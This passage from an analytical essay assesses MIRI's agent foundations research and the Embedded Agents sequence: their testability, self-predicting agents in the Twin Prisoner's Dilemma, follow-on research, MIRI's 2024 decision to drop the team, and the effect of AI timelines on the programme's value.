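Garrabrant's defence is hard to test. If ten years pass without a solution, he can reply that he always expected the work to take a long time. The programme doesn't commit to a particular path to a solution, so its progress can't be checked against a deadline or an expected result. This doesn't make it bad research, because much of basic mathematics is equally hard to judge this way, but outsiders have very little evidence for deciding whether to fund it.

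He did make one testable claim, that the work should survive large changes in the field. The field has changed greatly since 2018. The most capable systems are now language models, and nobody builds agents like the one in the five-and-ten problem, which acts by searching for proofs about its own source code. But some of the theory still fits the new systems surprisingly well. A language model learns to predict a single stream of text that includes both what it reads and what it writes, so Meulemans and colleagues consider agents that predict their own actions an appealing theoretical model of current AI agents. In this respect a language model is more like Emmy than Alexei, who never has to predict his own actions.

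The claim that embeddedness is a clue is riskier, and so more informative, because it implies that a good idea about one anomaly should also help with others.

Meulemans and colleagues' work is a partial test. Their agents treat themselves as part of the universe they are predicting. The theory also needs reflective oracles to secure the grain of truth, but this self-prediction changes how the agents deal with copies of themselves. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can influence the other. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Each agent scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so defecting is the standard game-theoretic choice.

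An agent that predicts itself and its twin together can treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. If it thinks the two will match with probability *q*, it expects 3*q* points from cooperating and *q* + 5(1 − *q*) from defecting. Cooperating is better when

$$3q>5-4q,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q>\tfrac{5}{7}\approx 0.71$$

The agents therefore don't have to be exact copies or see each other's code. Meulemans and colleagues point out that AI systems may resemble each other because they come from the same base model or have independently found similar solutions to a task. They also prove that an agent that favours simple hypotheses will expect some resemblance, because a universe with similar agents takes fewer bits to describe.

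Self-prediction bears on two of the sequence's four subproblems, world-models and decision theory, as the clue suggested it would. The success is modest, because the result about world-models also depends on the oracles. Treating one's own choice as evidence is an old approach called evidential decision theory, and it risks mistaking a correlation for a cause, like a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain. Self-prediction also does not explain how to trust a more capable successor or how to keep a subsystem from pursuing its own goal. An earlier objection applies here too. An agent outside its world could also discover that the things it cares about do not exist, so at least one of the anomalies does not come from embeddedness.

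### Later research

Another way to judge a programme without a stated destination is to look at what people did with it. The later posts that link to *Embedded Agents* include the start of several lines of research:

- *Embedded agency via abstraction* (2019) was John Wentworth's proposal to study how a small model can stand in for a much larger system.
- *Cartesian frames* (2020) are Garrabrant's formalism for the boundary between agent and environment.
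- *Finite factored sets* (2021), also by Garrabrant, are a method for working out the order of events in time from the structure of probabilities.
- *Selection theorems* (2021) are results about what kinds of agents evolution, training or markets tend to produce.
- *Non-dualistic universal intelligence* (2022) was an attempt to define intelligence without separating the agent from its surroundings.
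- *Boundaries*, or *membranes* (2023), became the name for work on what separates an agent from the rest of the world and how that could matter for safety.

A link does not prove that the sequence inspired the research. Garrabrant would probably have invented Cartesian frames without it, since he had been working on the same problems before he helped write it. Wentworth's work is better evidence that the sequence gave other people problems to work on, because he did not work for MIRI.

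The academic response is smaller but more explicit. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presented the formalism as a paper, with MIRI's support. Herrmann and Lopez-Wild were in the department of logic and philosophy of science at the University of California, Irvine, and all three thanked a research group there for discussing the work. Meulemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, cite Demski and Garrabrant for the shift to treating agents as part of their environment.

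These projects have produced definitions and theorems, which counts against the charge that the sequence leads nowhere. But none has solved any of the four subproblems for an agent smaller than its world. Even the diagnosis took years to become precise. Wyeth and Hutter still described AIXI's failures as an embedded agent as "commonly asserted" when they set out to prove them, seven years after the sequence appeared.

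### MIRI's change of course

MIRI's leaders began to lose confidence in agent foundations before the sequence came out. According to another comment in the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares decided in late 2016 or early 2017 that human-level AI was more likely to arrive before 2035 than they had thought. They doubted that anyone could solve agent foundations by then, so they put their own time into new, mostly unpublished research that Benya Fallenstein had started. They still wanted Garrabrant's team to continue. MIRI's leaders therefore already doubted that powerful AI was far off when Garrabrant wrote down that condition.

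Soares wrote in December 2020 that MIRI's unpublished research had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. His verdict did not cover agent foundations, which was a separate programme. MIRI's next statement, in January 2024, covered both. MIRI wrote that the field had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI". It also said it had kept the agent foundations team at the same size and made no effort to expand it.

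The same statement put policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more capable than humans. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that the organisation had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments could stop the development of more powerful AI for a very long time.

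In the summer of 2024 MIRI parted ways with the whole team, including Garrabrant. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about such work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes". It praised the team for some stellar work and for a real attempt at one of the most important problems. MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both.

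One reader found this hard to understand, arguing that the benefit of halting AI is the extra time it gives people, so an organisation that wants a halt should also want someone working on the problems they will need to solve. Someone replying from MIRI's side said that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and was open to more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. This person still thought it was good that the research existed.

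The exchange suggests that time was not the only reason. If the leaders had thought agent foundations would succeed given a few more decades, their plan to gain those decades would have been a reason to keep the team. According to a footnote in the January statement, Soares and Yudkowsky instead thought that people should not attempt alignment at their current level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make themselves smarter.

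One MIRI employee judged the work less harshly in a comment on MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal. A prospective donor had asked which projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell that they had achieved their goals. Giving a personal opinion, the employee called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" for its time and said it had produced a great deal of good research and that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also said that the research push of 2020 and 2021 had resulted in essentially nothing. The answer about agent foundations described the team's influence but did not mention a problem it had solved.

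Demski has continued the research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he wrote that people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to keep doing roughly what he had been doing. In his main project, on "tiling agents", he studies when an agent that can modify itself will preserve an important property, such as safety. He explained in the comments that the hard part is trusting something at least as intelligent as oneself, whose behaviour one can't predict in detail. This is the problem the sequence calls robust delegation, and it was still unsolved in 2024.

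Demski also thought secrecy had slowed MIRI's research, because people who work in private get less feedback. Some of his colleagues disagreed. If he is right, the slow progress was partly due to how MIRI organised its work, and is weaker evidence about whether the problems are too abstract to solve.

### How long the research has left

In a poll in autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when human-level AI would arrive. MIRI reported a median of nine years (2032) and a mean of 14.6 years, with one estimate of 52 years. As of December 2026, the median looks late, because METR thinks Anthropic's models may already have passed an early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

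A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a theory of embedded agency and dangerously capable AI each have a constant chance of arriving in any given year, and that the theory has a median waiting time of 30 years. If the median wait for the AI is *a* years, the theory comes first with probability

$$\frac{a}{a+30}$$

The theory has a 50 per cent chance of coming first if *a* is 30 years, 23 per cent if it is nine years and 9 per cent if it is three. The 30-year figure is only an illustration, but the pattern holds for any slow programme. Shorter timelines greatly reduce the value of the research but don't make it worthless. A long halt to AI development would raise *a* again, which is why MIRI's reader expected MIRI to keep funding the team.

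The model assumes that people do the research at a constant speed. A commenter on the 2024 announcement had drafted an open letter against dropping the team, which argued in part that this research should be ready for a period when AI systems do much of the work. Demski also wanted to use modern AI to speed up safety research. This hope is more realistic now than it was in 2024, because AI systems can prove hard theorems and much of agent foundations is mathematics.

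But most of the sequence's problems require finding the right definitions, rather than proving theorems. A machine can check whether a given agent satisfies a given definition of a good action counterfactual, but Demski and Garrabrant complain that nobody knows what the definition should be. A proof checker can't determine whether a proposed definition captures the right idea. AI may be able to help with that too, but people would then have to trust its judgement about the concepts they wanted to use to decide whether to trust it.

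### The lack of written criticism

Many alignment researchers doubted agent foundations, but it attracted very little sustained criticism. A LessWrong user once asked for critiques of the agenda, which suggests that there was no standard one. Ngo's essay on realism about rationality came out before the sequence and was about a mindset more than a body of work. nostalgebraist's argument began as a comment, and Shah set out his objections in newsletter opinions and replies to other people's posts.

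The anonymous critic who argued with Altair in 2025 called the essay they were answering a good occasion to express disapproval of agent foundations research in general. The critic said that almost every attempt on LessWrong to explain the subject had been just as unsatisfying, and blamed the subject rather than the writers.

Part of the reason is probably that the sequence gave critics little to attack, since it has no plan that they could show would fail. In another discussion, someone argued that people find it hard to believe in agent foundations because they can't picture a concrete way for it to make a big difference. The researcher defending it was surprised that anyone on LessWrong would need an explanation of why the work might matter. People who were unconvinced could also easily work on something else. The programme employed only a few researchers, so a long refutation would have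 saved very little money or effort.

The silence is therefore weak evidence that the research was sound. It also hurt the researchers, who rarely heard in detail what would have changed a sceptic's mind. A reader commenting on MIRI's 2024 announcement asked for a postmortem on the team's work. About a year and a half later, the prospective donor was still asking how MIRI could tell which of its projects had succeeded.
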